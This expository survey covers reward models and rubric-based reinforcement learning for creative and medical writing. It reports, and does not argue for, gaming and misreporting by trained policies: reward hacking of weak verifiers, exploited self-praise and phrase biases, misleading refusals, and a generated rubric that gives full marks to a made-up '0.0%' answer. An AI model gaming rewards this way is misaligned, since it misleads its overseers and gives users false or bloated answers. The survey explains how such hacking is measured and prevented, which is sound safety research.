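Ordinary preference data contains many pairs in which one response is faulty, so a reward model can do well by detecting errors. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues (2026) built WritingPreferenceBench to remove this shortcut. It has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs in eight genres, including fiction, poetry, advertising and functional documents such as product manuals.

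Twenty language models wrote the texts. The researchers screened out responses with serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear violations of the prompt. Trained annotators then scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 2 meant competent but predictable and 3 meant creative and fit for publication. The benchmark includes a pair of texts if at least two of three annotators agreed on which was better and the scores differed by at least one point.

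On the new benchmark, four standard reward models, which return a score without reasoning, chose the better text 52.7% of the time on average, and fourteen AI judges averaged 53.9%. Three reward models that reason before scoring averaged about 65% across the two languages, but individual results ranged from 50.3% to 81.8%. Some reward models reach 95% on RewardBench, where many pairs can be told apart by a safety violation, a factual error or a failure to follow instructions.

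The paper's summary presents 81.8% as the result for reasoning reward models in general, but it is one model's result on the English pairs. Reasoning alone doesn't seem to explain it, since AI judges that reasoned at length were no more accurate than others, and in LitBench reasoning made a trained model worse. How the successful model learned to judge may matter more than the fact that it writes out its reasoning.

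The paper describes the pairs as matched for length, but the preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, so a preference for long texts could have produced some correct choices. The paper also reports identical English scores in every genre for two standard reward models, which is probably a copying error.

Results varied greatly by genre. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the annotators on 80% of English poetry pairs and 35% of English script pairs. The percentages suggest there were only about 25 poetry pairs and 23 script pairs, so the difference may be partly chance. But 13 of the 14 judges agreed with the annotators on less than half of the script pairs, and three agreed on only 17%, which is hard to explain by chance. The judges apparently share a preference that the annotators don't, so a policy trained to write scripts using feedback from one of these judges would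 receive a misleading signal.

The labels in this benchmark come from annotators who had spent eight hours learning a common scale that explicitly places originality above competence, so part of their agreement was taught. The preferred English texts scored 2.9 on average and the rejected ones 1.6, a large difference by the annotators' standard. A scorer that can't detect such differences is unlikely to find smaller ones between two rollouts from the same policy. It might still predict another group's taste, as the best judges did with Reddit's voters.

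### A judge that compares rollouts

The drop in accuracy appears on more than one benchmark. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba tested two public reward models that reach 94% to 95% on RewardBench. The same models were right on 56% to 57% of the researchers' own Chinese creative-writing pairs. The team then trained a policy with a judge that compares two texts instead of scoring one.

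The judge reads the prompt and both texts. It writes principles suited to the task, critiques the texts against them, and scores each text from 0 to 10. For a lighthouse story, one principle might be that the keeper's isolation should affect what he does. The researchers trained the judge on pairs with known human preferences, rewarding it when it gave the preferred text the higher score.

Jia and colleagues call the resulting reward verifiable. The judge's verdicts can be checked against human labels during its training, but nothing checks the scores it later gives to stories. The policy is learning from an AI judge that learned from human preferences.

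A comparison needs a second text, and any fixed one would become too easy to beat as the policy improved. The researchers therefore pick one of the policy's 16 rollouts at random and compare every rollout with it. Those that beat it get an advantage of +1 and the others −1, with no further rescaling. Suppose the judge ranks the stories perfectly and the chosen one is the $k$-th best. Then $k-1$ stories beat it, and the advantages add up to

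$$(k-1) - (16-k+1) = 2k - 18$$

The rewards sum to zero if the comparison story ranks ninth, and the sum averages −1 over all possible choices of that story, so the rewards nearly cancel across many draws. If the comparison story is very good or very bad, almost every rollout gets the same advantage. The researchers therefore discard the prompt when the sum exceeds 60% of the group size in either direction. With a perfect judge, this would keep only prompts whose comparison story ranked 5 to 13.

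This prevents flat groups, but it hides how much better one text is than the other. A story that barely beats the comparison text gets the same reward as one that is far better. If two stories are equally good and the judge picks one arbitrarily, the winner still gets the full +1.

The researchers trained Qwen3-32B-Base, which had only been pretrained, with this judge and, separately, with a standard reward model and GRPO. WritingBench is a public benchmark. The in-house evaluator is another reward model, which the researchers say agrees closely with people. The last column shows how much of the average response was the policy's explanation of how well it had met the request.

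| Training | WritingBench | In-house evaluator | Self-explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 1.23 | Not reported |
| Standard reward model | 8.87 | 2.83 | 22% |
| Comparing judge (Writing-Zero) | 8.29 | 3.84 | 4% |

The policy trained with the standard reward model received the highest score on WritingBench even though many of its responses had become gibberish. That reward model was more accurate on the creative-writing pairs than the comparing judge, at 64.7% against 57.5%. Accuracy on existing texts was not a reliable guide to the results of training, as was also the case when Liu and colleagues' policy won creative-writing comparisons with misleading refusals.

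The researchers introduced the comparing judge and the new way of assigning advantages together, so the experiment doesn't show which made the difference. Human readers evaluated only a related model, Writing-R1, which started from a fine-tuned model. On 166 prompts, they preferred it to its starting model 47 times, rated the two equal 106 times and preferred the starting model 13 times. Against a version trained with the standard reward model, it was better 28 times, equal 120 times and worse 18 times, a difference that could be chance. The human evaluation therefore supports this kind of training for writing, but gives little evidence that comparing responses works better than scoring them.

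### Treating published authors as the standard

If judges rate AI prose above good human prose, training against them will produce more AI prose. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found this preference in sections of academic papers. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 chose between the original section and a language model's version, and picked the model's version 63.5% to 84.6% of the time, depending on which model wrote and which judged. When the judge scored both versions against criteria written by a model, the model's version always scored higher.

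Their remedy, RL-XAR, uses published writing to correct the judge. A language model writes scoring criteria for each passage by following a set of general instructions. Another model repeatedly revises those instructions to widen the gap

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[s(y_{\text{expert}}) - s(y_{\text{model}})\big]$$

where $s$ is the judge's score, $y_{\text{expert}}$ is the published text and $y_{\text{model}}$ is a model's attempt at the same passage. The method needs no new human ratings because it assumes that the published text is better.

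For stories, the researchers took passages from public-domain books and dropped any passage if a model could recite even a short stretch of it, such as 20 consecutive words. To learn the criteria, they chose prize-winning authors and favoured their less-read works. They gave the policy, Qwen3.5-27B, a story up to the middle of a scene, and it had to continue in the same style at about the same length as the original.

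After GRPO training on 2,290 such examples, the policy's score rose from 2.8 to 8.2 on a scale where the authors' own continuations score 10. The best of the other models, Claude 5 Opus, scored 6.8. GPT-5.6 gave these scores. It had not been the judge in training, but it applied the kind of criteria that only the policy had trained on.

The researchers also compared continuations themselves, without knowing which model wrote them, and preferred the trained policy to its starting model in 19 of 20 cases. They noted that the starting model matched the original style poorly and often used clichéd similes. This is a strong result for a small test, although the researchers were judging their own method. They didn't compare the policy with Claude or with the original authors, so the AI judge's judgments are the only evidence for its lead over other models.

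Widening the gap between human and AI text can also reward signs of human authorship unrelated to quality. On academic papers, the researchers found that the learned criteria scored high-quality human writing 1.39 points above GPT-5.6's and low-quality human writing only 0.37 points above it, which suggests the criteria respond to quality. The researchers report no such test for stories. Most public-domain books are old, so criteria that separate them from AI prose might partly reward an old-fashioned style.

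The trained policy's prose did drift in some measurable ways.

| Feature | Authors | Starting model | RL-XAR | RL-XAR with surface reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per sentence | 17.1 | 13.4 | 27.1 | 19.7 |
| Paragraphs per passage | 6.9 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| Semicolons per 100 words | 0.91 | 0.15 | 1.44 | 0.93 |
| Question and exclamation marks per 100 words | 1.11 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Different words as a share of all words | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
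| Judge's score | 10.0 | 2.8 | 8.2 | 8.2 |

The starting model's sentences were too short, but RL-XAR made them too long and produced only half as many paragraphs as the authors had written. To correct this, Li and colleagues wrote a program that compares such features of the generated text with those of the author's passage, and they multiplied the reward by its result. Sentence length, paragraph count and semicolon use then moved back towards the authors' values.

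The judge gave both versions 8.2, so its score apparently depended little on changes that a reader would notice at once. A program can supply part of the feedback by counting semicolons, but it can't determine whether this story needs them, and matching the authors' averages doesn't make a passage good.

Training on one set of criteria can also make a policy worse on others, as happened in the work on academic papers. After the first round of training, the policy scored 11.0 on the criteria it had trained on, above the human texts. On a second set of criteria, learned from its remaining weaknesses, it scored 7.0, down from the untrained model's 10.4. Training on both sets reversed the drop. The story policy went through only one round, so a second set of criteria might reveal a similar drop.

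### Why the range of stories narrows

A policy can improve every individual story and still write the same one too often. Ignore the penalty for drifting from the starting model for a moment. The average reward is then

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

This is a weighted average, so it can't be higher than the highest score. The policy therefore does best by always writing the highest-scoring story, even if a hundred others score only a hundredth of a point lower. A reward that scores each story by itself gives no credit for variety. According to Rad and colleagues' theory, described earlier, GRPO can also narrow the range among outputs with equal rewards.

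The drift penalty counteracts this because it measures the whole distribution of outputs. How much it helps depends on its strength $\beta$. In the earlier example, where 60% of readers prefer plain lighthouse stories and 40% lyrical ones, the score gap is $\log 1.5$, or about 0.4. If the starting model writes both styles equally often and every story in a style gets the same score, the exact solution of the penalised objective gives

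$$\frac{\pi(\text{plain})}{\pi(\text{lyrical})} = e^{(\log 1.5)/\beta} = 1.5^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, the trained policy writes plain stories 60% of the time, which happens to match the share of readers who prefer them. With $\beta = 0.1$, it writes them 98% of the time. The reward model represents the readers' split correctly in both cases, but training turns a modest majority into near-uniformity because it optimizes for the highest score.

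A judge like the one used for Writing-Zero could strengthen the effect. If it reliably picks what the majority prefers, and even a narrow majority prefers plain stories to lyrical ones, the plain story wins every time and receives the full reward.

There are few direct measurements of how much a policy's stories for the same prompt differ from each other. The main results for Writing-Zero and RL-XAR cover the quality of responses instead. Vocabulary variety fell slightly under RL-XAR, from 0.58 to 0.55, but this measures the words within a passage, and stories with rich vocabularies could still all be about a widowed keeper. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite earlier research in which relying on AI for creative writing made the stories less diverse as a group, but that research concerns how people use models and doesn't isolate the effect of training with a reward.

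WritingPreferenceBench offers indirect evidence of how much good writing varies. The lengths of its preferred English texts have a standard deviation of 1,802 words, against 593 for the rejected ones. The preferred texts were longer, which explains part of the difference, but their lengths also vary more in proportion to the average. Ying and colleagues interpret this as a sign that good writing takes many more forms than mediocre writing, which converges on a formula. If they are right, a policy that settles on one form misses some of the ways a story can be good.

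A direct test would sample many lighthouse stories before and after training and have readers sort them by plot, character and style. Developers could also reward differences within a group of rollouts, since GRPO already generates several stories for each prompt. They would need to pair this reward with a reliable measure of quality, because writing nonsense is the easiest way to make a story differ from the others in its group.

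## Rubrics that score text one criterion at a time

A judge that gives a story a single score has to combine craft, originality and much else into one number, and nobody can tell afterwards what the number stands for. A rubric breaks the judgment up. It is a list of weighted criteria for one prompt, and a language model, the verifier, decides for each criterion whether the text meets it. Desirable features have positive weights and undesirable ones have negative weights. Let $g_k(y)$ be 1 if the verifier finds that text $y$ meets criterion $k$, and 0 otherwise. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the reward as

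$$R(y) = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k(y) + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,\big(1-g_k(y)\big)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

A text earns a feature's weight if the feature is desirable and present or undesirable and absent. The reward is the earned weight divided by the total weight, so it stays between 0 and 1.

Suppose a developer writes four criteria for the lighthouse story and the policy produces two stories. In "The Letter", Tom trims the wick every evening until he learns by letter that a machine will replace him, so he packs his bag and leaves. The story reports this in four flat sentences. In "The Lamp", a keeper lights the lamp each night for a ship he knows has sunk. Nothing has changed by the last line, and readers find the story moving.

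| Criterion | Weight | Points for "The Letter" | Points for "The Lamp" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The main character keeps a lighthouse | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| The story describes a concrete detail of the work | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| The keeper's situation changes by the end | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| The story contains a stock phrase such as "little did he know" | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward | | 10/10 = 1.0 | 6/10 = 0.6 |

GRPO would make the dull story more likely, even though the verifier answered every question correctly. The developer could add the criterion "the story is moving", but deciding whether a text meets it is the kind of judgment the rubric was supposed to break into smaller parts. Once every rollout meets all four criteria, they all score 1, so GRPO has no difference in reward to learn from.

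Still, there are good reasons to expect rubrics to help. The raters in *Safe RLHF* agreed more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately than when they gave one overall preference. A developer can also check which criteria raised the reward, which a single score doesn't allow.

### Gains over a single rating

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical and science prompts, each with its own rubric. The best version scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond than policies trained on a judge's single rating. These gains are relative, so a 31% gain would raise a score from 0.30 to 0.39. With rubrics, the results also depended less on the size of the judge.

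Neither figure is based on human readers' judgments. HealthBench consists of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria that doctors wrote, but a model usually decides whether a response meets them. This closely resembles the training, so a policy that has learned to satisfy rubrics has an advantage. The smaller gain, on GPQA-Diamond, is more independent of the training because that benchmark is a multiple-choice science test with an answer key.

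*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) had people judge stories, but its training rewards came from a frozen copy of Qwen3-4B, the model being trained, on the premise that judging is easier than writing. The judge compares every pair of rollouts on one criterion at a time, and a rollout's reward for that criterion is the share of the other rollouts it beats. Training starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion carries half the weight, and the earlier ones share the rest equally. With 8 rollouts per prompt, the judge makes 364 comparisons for each prompt once all 13 criteria are in use.

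Three professional annotators compared 500 pairs of stories from the trained and untrained models, and preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs. If ties weren't allowed, two annotators agreed about 81% of the time on average, compared with roughly 70% for the trained readers who compared human and AI excerpts. The difference between the two models was therefore probably easy to see.

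The comparison with other training methods relies on AI judges. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 preferred each trained policy to the untrained model on two creative-writing benchmarks.

| Criteria during training | Scoring | FictionBench | Creative Writing V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All from the start | Absolute scores | 57.5% | 61.1% |
| All from the start | Comparisons | 69.6% | 68.2% |
| Added one by one | Absolute scores | 55.7% | 61.4% |
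| Added one by one | Comparisons | 73.9% | 69.3% |

Most of the gain came from comparing stories instead of scoring them. Adding the criteria gradually contributed another 4.3 points on one benchmark and 1.1 on the other. Both gains were smaller than the variation in results from changing the order of the criteria. On HealthBench the pattern was reversed, and adding criteria gradually with absolute scores did almost as well as the full method. Motwani and colleagues suggest that comparisons add little when a question has a clear answer, such as whether a response lists all the side effects, but make it easier to judge the quality of a plot.

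None of the four conditions compares stories on overall quality without a rubric. The human evaluation therefore confirms that the training improved the stories, but not that the criteria caused the improvement.

### What developers use and what it costs

In the training runs described earlier, DeepSeek scored R1's responses to general prompts with a single number from a reward model rather than a rubric. Alibaba's judge for Writing-Zero came closer to using a rubric, since it wrote its own principles for each prompt.

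Cost limits how good the verifier can be. In one of the medical runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the policy went through 12,519 prompts five times, writing 16 responses to each prompt on each pass, so the verifier had about a million responses to check against a rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists prices at which Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini per input token and 25 times as much per output token. Mahmoud and colleagues say that weak verifiers remain a common choice partly because they are cheap.

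### When the verifier gives credit by mistake

A rubric reward can mislead because the verifier misapplies the rubric or because the rubric describes quality poorly. Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI designed their experiments to distinguish these two problems.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on medical and science prompts with either GPT-4o-mini or the much stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then scored the same responses with the same rubrics, so any gap between the verifier's scores and the panel's came from how the models applied the rubrics.

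Every 25 steps, the researchers had the policy answer 300 test prompts and looked for criteria that the training verifier now credited but hadn't credited at the previous check. They called the share of these new credits that the panel rejected the exploitation rate:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_{c \in B} w_c}{\sum_{c \in A} w_c}$$

Here $A$ is the set of newly credited criteria across all test prompts, $B$ is the subset that all three panel models reject, and $w_c$ is the weight of criterion $c$.

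| Prompts | Training verifier | Agreement with the panel before training | New credits the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

In medicine, only 10.3% of the weak verifier's judgments were mistaken credits before training. Mistaken credits became more common because training reinforced whatever earned credit, and late in the run the panel rejected nearly two thirds of new credits. The weak verifier's reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters reached higher panel scores, but their exploitation rates rose by about as much.

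The trend is more informative than the level. A criterion that changes from unmet to met is often a borderline case on which good judges also disagree, and the policy's text varies between checks anyway.

Some of the 15% to 21% may be the panel's own mistakes, because the strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with experts about as closely as the panel members did. On a separate set of medical responses that experts had marked, the panel members scored 79.7 to 80.9 on macro-F1, a measure of agreement that gives met and unmet criteria equal weight. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 and GPT-4o-mini 76.3.

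HealthBench provides a check, with GPT-4.1 applying criteria that doctors wrote. With the weak verifier, the policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong verifier, the score was 0.316 at step 450.

The researchers had language models sort 53,447 mistaken credits by cause. In 36% of cases, the response met only some of a criterion's several requirements. For the lighthouse story, the verifier might credit "the keeper saves a sailor and comes to regret it" when the story contains only the rescue. In 35%, the verifier credited something the response never stated, for example by inferring from the keeper's living alone that he is grieving. In the remaining 29%, it accepted something only related to the criterion, such as a storm when the criterion requires the lamp to fail. The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these mistakes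 as the strong one, but the proportions of the three causes were nearly the same.

A stricter verifier isn't always the remedy for fiction. A medical answer that only hints at a warning may harm someone, but a story is often better if it leaves the keeper's grief unsaid. A verifier that accepts only explicit statements would teach the policy to state the grief outright. The experiments covered only medicine and science, so they don't show how often this would happen.

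### Noticing the errors during training

A developer who can't afford a panel needs another way to tell when to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues propose the self-internalization gap, which uses only the policy's own probabilities. They give the policy the rubric $C$ along with the prompt $x$, sample responses $y$, and measure how likely the policy would have been to write them without the rubric:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, C)}\left[\frac{\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x, C)}{|y|}\right]$$

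where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. The value is normally negative and approaches zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. In all four runs, $\Delta$ had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score, and it peaked within 100 steps of that score. With the weak verifier, the training reward gave no such warning and was still rising at the end.

This works because the policy follows a rubric well when it can read one. With the medical criteria in its prompt, the untrained model scored 0.75 with the panel, while the policy trained with the weak verifier never scored above 0.38 without the criteria. But the measure treats the rubric as the goal, so it can't detect a bad rubric.

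Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted biases in the reward so that they would know what the policy was exploiting. The four biases favoured particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a fixed format. Each was planted in two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions, which made eight cases. As mentioned earlier, policies exploited six of them. One judge scored each response normally, and a second added 0.5 if it found the favoured feature. The policy trained on the sum, and hacking began when the sum diverged from the normal score and the feature became common among high-scoring responses.

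The researchers then compared the odds of finding the feature in successful and unsuccessful responses during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. Hacking began at steps 68 and 116 in two cases where the odds were about equal (ratios of 1.02 and 1.09). It began much later, at steps 478 and 460, when the odds were about half as high in successful responses (ratios of 0.53 and 0.57). There were only six cases, but the pattern resembles Egashira and colleagues' finding that trigger phrases spread more easily when they occur alongside correct answers.

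Self-praise did the most damage. On health questions, training with the normal judge raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. In the instruction task, the same bonus cut the score on an instruction-following test from 31.7 to 23.7. Yet on Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares responses, this policy scored 10.5 and the untrained model 10.3, so a developer who looked only at that benchmark would have missed the damage.

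Wang and colleagues also built an agent that reads the prompts, responses and scores in the training log and looks for the step at which hacking begins. Planted biases make it possible to test such a detector, because in an ordinary run nobody knows when hacking began.

### What the rubric leaves out

A verifier that applies an incomplete rubric correctly still gives a misleading reward. To measure this, Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical policy trained with the strong verifier and had the panel compare it with the untrained model, both with and without the rubric. With the rubric, the judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. (The counts that leave out ties give 86.3% and 82.2%.)

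The judges without the rubric also rated each response from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics probably explain much of this. Of the total weight, 90.2% went to criteria that reward a response for containing something, and only 8.6% to criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content. A developer can easily list symptoms that an answer should mention, but not every way in which it could be bloated or subtly wrong. During training, responses grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more claims, including more false ones. The share of content criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of fault-avoidance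 criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. These are correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test whether a better-balanced rubric would have prevented the decline.

However, the judges without the rubric had instructions to pay special attention to factual correctness and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate response. Such errors were the trained policy's main weakness, so the instructions probably widened the gap. On HealthBench questions the judges were more evenly divided, preferring the untrained model in 57% of the comparisons without a tie. No people compared the responses, and the researchers ran each training configuration only once.

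The two sources of error also add up. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science, compared with about one point and 0.31 with the strong verifier. Better verification removed more than half of the decline in both subjects, and Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the rest to the rubric.

The same effect occurs on a smaller scale in story writing. Motwani and colleagues trained policies on a single criterion, such as character development, for 200 steps. The stories kept improving on that criterion, but an AI judge's rating of their overall quality peaked around step 100 and then declined. The researchers therefore add a new criterion every 100 steps.

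### Rubrics that reward the wrong answer

Writing a rubric for every prompt takes a lot of expert time, so developers often have a language model write them. Some of the model's criteria may be wrong. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) looked for such criteria using questions that the supplied evidence can't answer, where an honest response has to say that the evidence is insufficient.

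One task required an exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The evidence included no such number and no trials of preventing infection. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that gave full marks on one criterion for "0.0%", on the reasoning that no trials means no effect. An answer of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

The researchers tested eleven models as rubric writers. Claude Opus 5 read each rubric and wrote an answer to maximise the score, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 graded it. A rubric counted as exploited if this answer scored at least as high as the honest one and Opus 5 judged that it violated a prepared list of what the evidence allows. On 150 tasks, the share of rubrics exploited ranged from 8% for those by Opus 5 to 26% for those by GPT-5.4-mini. On 45 tasks chosen because several rubric writers had already failed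 on them, the share ranged from 36% to 98%, while rubrics based on the prepared lists were never exploited.

Telling the rubric writers to reward faithful use of the evidence helped only partly. For Sonnet 5, the rate on the difficult tasks fell from 67% to 49%.

The percentages depend heavily on which model makes the final check. With the same rubrics, answers and scores, the share of one set counted as exploited was 33% with Opus 5, 76% with GPT-5.6-sol and 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The attacker could also read the rubric, whereas a policy in training gets only the rewards and has to discover the flaw by trial and error. The results show that generated rubrics have exploitable flaws, but not how often a policy would find them during training.

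### Changing the target

A policy can exploit a fixed rubric throughout training. *Rubric Dropout* makes the target less predictable by ignoring a random subset of the criteria, usually 30% to 50%, at each training step. It scores all rollouts for a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them.

To see why this might help, let $\delta_k$ be a rollout's result on criterion $k$ minus the group's average, so that its total lead over the group is $\sum_k w_k \delta_k$. If each criterion drops out with probability $f$, the average lead shrinks by the factor $1-f$ for every rollout, which makes no difference after GRPO rescales the rewards. The variance of the lead is

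$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\, \delta_k^2$$

Suppose two stories are both 4 points ahead, the first because of a single criterion and the second because of four criteria worth a point each. With $f = 0.5$, both leads average 2, but the variance is 4 for the first and 1 for the second. The first story's reward is less dependable, so a trick that satisfies only that one criterion should spread more slowly. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not a proven explanation.

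They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gold judge, scored the policies on questions from other datasets. The table gives these scores for the 8-billion-parameter policy.

| Test | Dropout | Best score | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard | None | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| HealthBench-Hard | About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| ResearchQA | None | 67.5 | 50.4 |
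| ResearchQA | About 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout hardly raised the best score. It mainly reduced the damage from training too long, and even with dropout the score on ResearchQA fell 16 points from its peak. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have given a better policy than continuing with dropout, but finding the peak requires a gold judge or a substitute such as the self-internalization gap. The researchers trained one policy per condition, so small differences may be due to chance.

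Dropout also works less well when criteria repeat each other. If two criteria reward the same thing and each is independently dropped half the time, at least one survives 75% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore tried dropping similar criteria together, which improved the gold scores further at every model size. The evidence for fiction is mixed. When Motwani and colleagues dropped criteria at random, the win rate against the untrained model rose from 57.5% to 65.7% on FictionBench but fell from 61.1% to 55.4% on Creative Writing V3.

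### Attacking the rubric before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, repair the rubric itself. One model tries to write a bad response that earns full marks. If the verifier gives it full marks and a separate judge confirms a serious flaw, another model revises the rubric to catch that flaw. A reviewer then checks that the revision hasn't spoiled other criteria. The process repeats for up to seven rounds. In one example, a response correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia, which the original rubric misses because it checks only the name.

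The researchers first tested the rubrics on pairs of responses where the better one was known. A verifier using their rubrics picked the better response 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one go. The number of criteria barely grew, so the gain came from better criteria.

They then trained three policies on 2,000 user prompts with each kind of rubric. The repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, all judged by GPT-4.1. For Qwen2.5-3B, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 15.6% to 24.3%, compared with 22.8% for the best competing rubrics. For the more capable Qwen3-4B, it rose only from 40.0% to 42.4%, compared with 41.7% for the rubrics written in one go. The gains remained after corrections for length and formatting. The researchers call this indirect evidence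 of less reward hacking, which they didn't measure directly.

This method might well produce "The Letter" as an attack on the lighthouse rubric, since the story earns full marks in four flat sentences. The repair would begin only if the separate judge, which works without a rubric, recognised the story as dull. RL-XAR doesn't need such a judgment because it assumes that a published passage is better than the model's attempt. Both methods therefore depend on something other than the rubric to determine which text is better.

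## Rewards from reference texts and from reconstructing the input

A good text that already exists can supply the reward without a rubric or a judge's opinion of quality. For the lighthouse prompt, a developer could take one finished story and reward the policy for writing something like it. Other researchers use no finished story and instead reward an output if a model can reconstruct the prompt from it. Both methods replace judging how good the text is with an easier check, so the reward is useful only where the result of that check matches the text's quality.

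### Counting the words shared with a reference

Word overlap takes the least compute of any measure of likeness, and in 2025 Chang and colleagues proposed using BLEU, a word-overlap score from translation, as a reward for instructions of all kinds. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* compares this with several other rewards. GPT-4o-mini generated the references. The scores below are averages over five tests of instruction-following. An AI judge does all the scoring in three of the tests and part of it in a fourth. The two Qwen models had only been pretrained, while the Llama model could already follow instructions.

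| Training | Prompts | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 9.6 | 11.6 | 40.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 10,000 | 26.7 | 36.3 | 43.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 100,000 | 30.5 | 38.5 | 44.8 |
| RL, BLEU | 10,000 | 23.8 | 31.6 | 39.4 |
| RL, probability of the reference | 10,000 | 27.5 | 36.7 | 43.3 |
| RL, reward model | 10,000 | 28.8 | 37.3 | 44.3 |
| RL, keywords and style (RLVRR) | 10,000 | 31.1 | 39.8 | 46.3 |

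Using BLEU as the reward helped the pretrained models a lot, probably because almost any resemblance to an assistant's answer is progress for a model that doesn't yet answer questions. It made the Llama model slightly worse. Every model did better when trained to imitate the same references than when rewarded for its BLEU score against them.

As in translation, overlap gives little weight to the words that matter most. When asked whether Facebook had changed its name, the 3B policy trained with BLEU wrote a long answer full of relevant names and dates, but it began with "No". The correct answer was "Yes", and getting it wrong removes only one matching word.

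### The probability of the reference

Two other methods from 2025, VeriFree and RLPR, compute a reward without comparing texts, and the only outside help they need is a reference answer. The policy reasons about the prompt, and the reward is the probability it then gives to the reference answer. For example, if the prompt asks for 17 × 24 and the policy works out that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, it will give "408" a probability close to 1, so this reasoning gets a high reward.

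For long texts, the probability of the exact wording is practically zero. If the policy gives each of 400 tokens a probability of 0.8, the whole text has a probability of about $10^{-39}$, so the reward has to be some kind of average over the tokens. This average measures how well the policy's reasoning predicts the reference. Suppose the reference story ends with the keeper leaving and the policy plans a better story in which he stays. The plan lowers the reward because it makes the reference less predictable. The story that the policy would have written is never scored.

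In the table, RLPR did almost exactly as well as supervised fine-tuning on the same number of prompts. This is plausible, since both methods make the reference text more probable. The test may be unfair to RLPR, because researchers had tried methods like it only on short answers.

### Keywords in the right order

*From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* proposes the method in the last row of the table, reinforcement learning with verifiable reference-based rewards (RLVRR). Before training, GPT-4o-mini lists the key points that an answer should cover. For each point, it picks keywords of one or two words from the reference. Together, the keywords make up about 15% of the text. GPT-4o-mini also writes three to six short programs that check features of the reference's style, such as length, number of paragraphs and use of lists, and gives each program a weight.

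During training, a program finds the keywords in each rollout. Let $K_z^m$ be the sequence of keywords for point $m$ as they occur in the reference $z$, and $K_y^m$ the sequence in the rollout $y$. The content reward over $M$ points is

$$r_c = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{\text{length of the longest common subsequence of } K_z^m \text{ and } K_y^m}{\max\big(|K_z^m|,\,|K_y^m|\big)}$$

A common subsequence is a series of keywords that appears in the same order in both texts, possibly with other keywords in between. The final reward averages this score with the weighted style checks.

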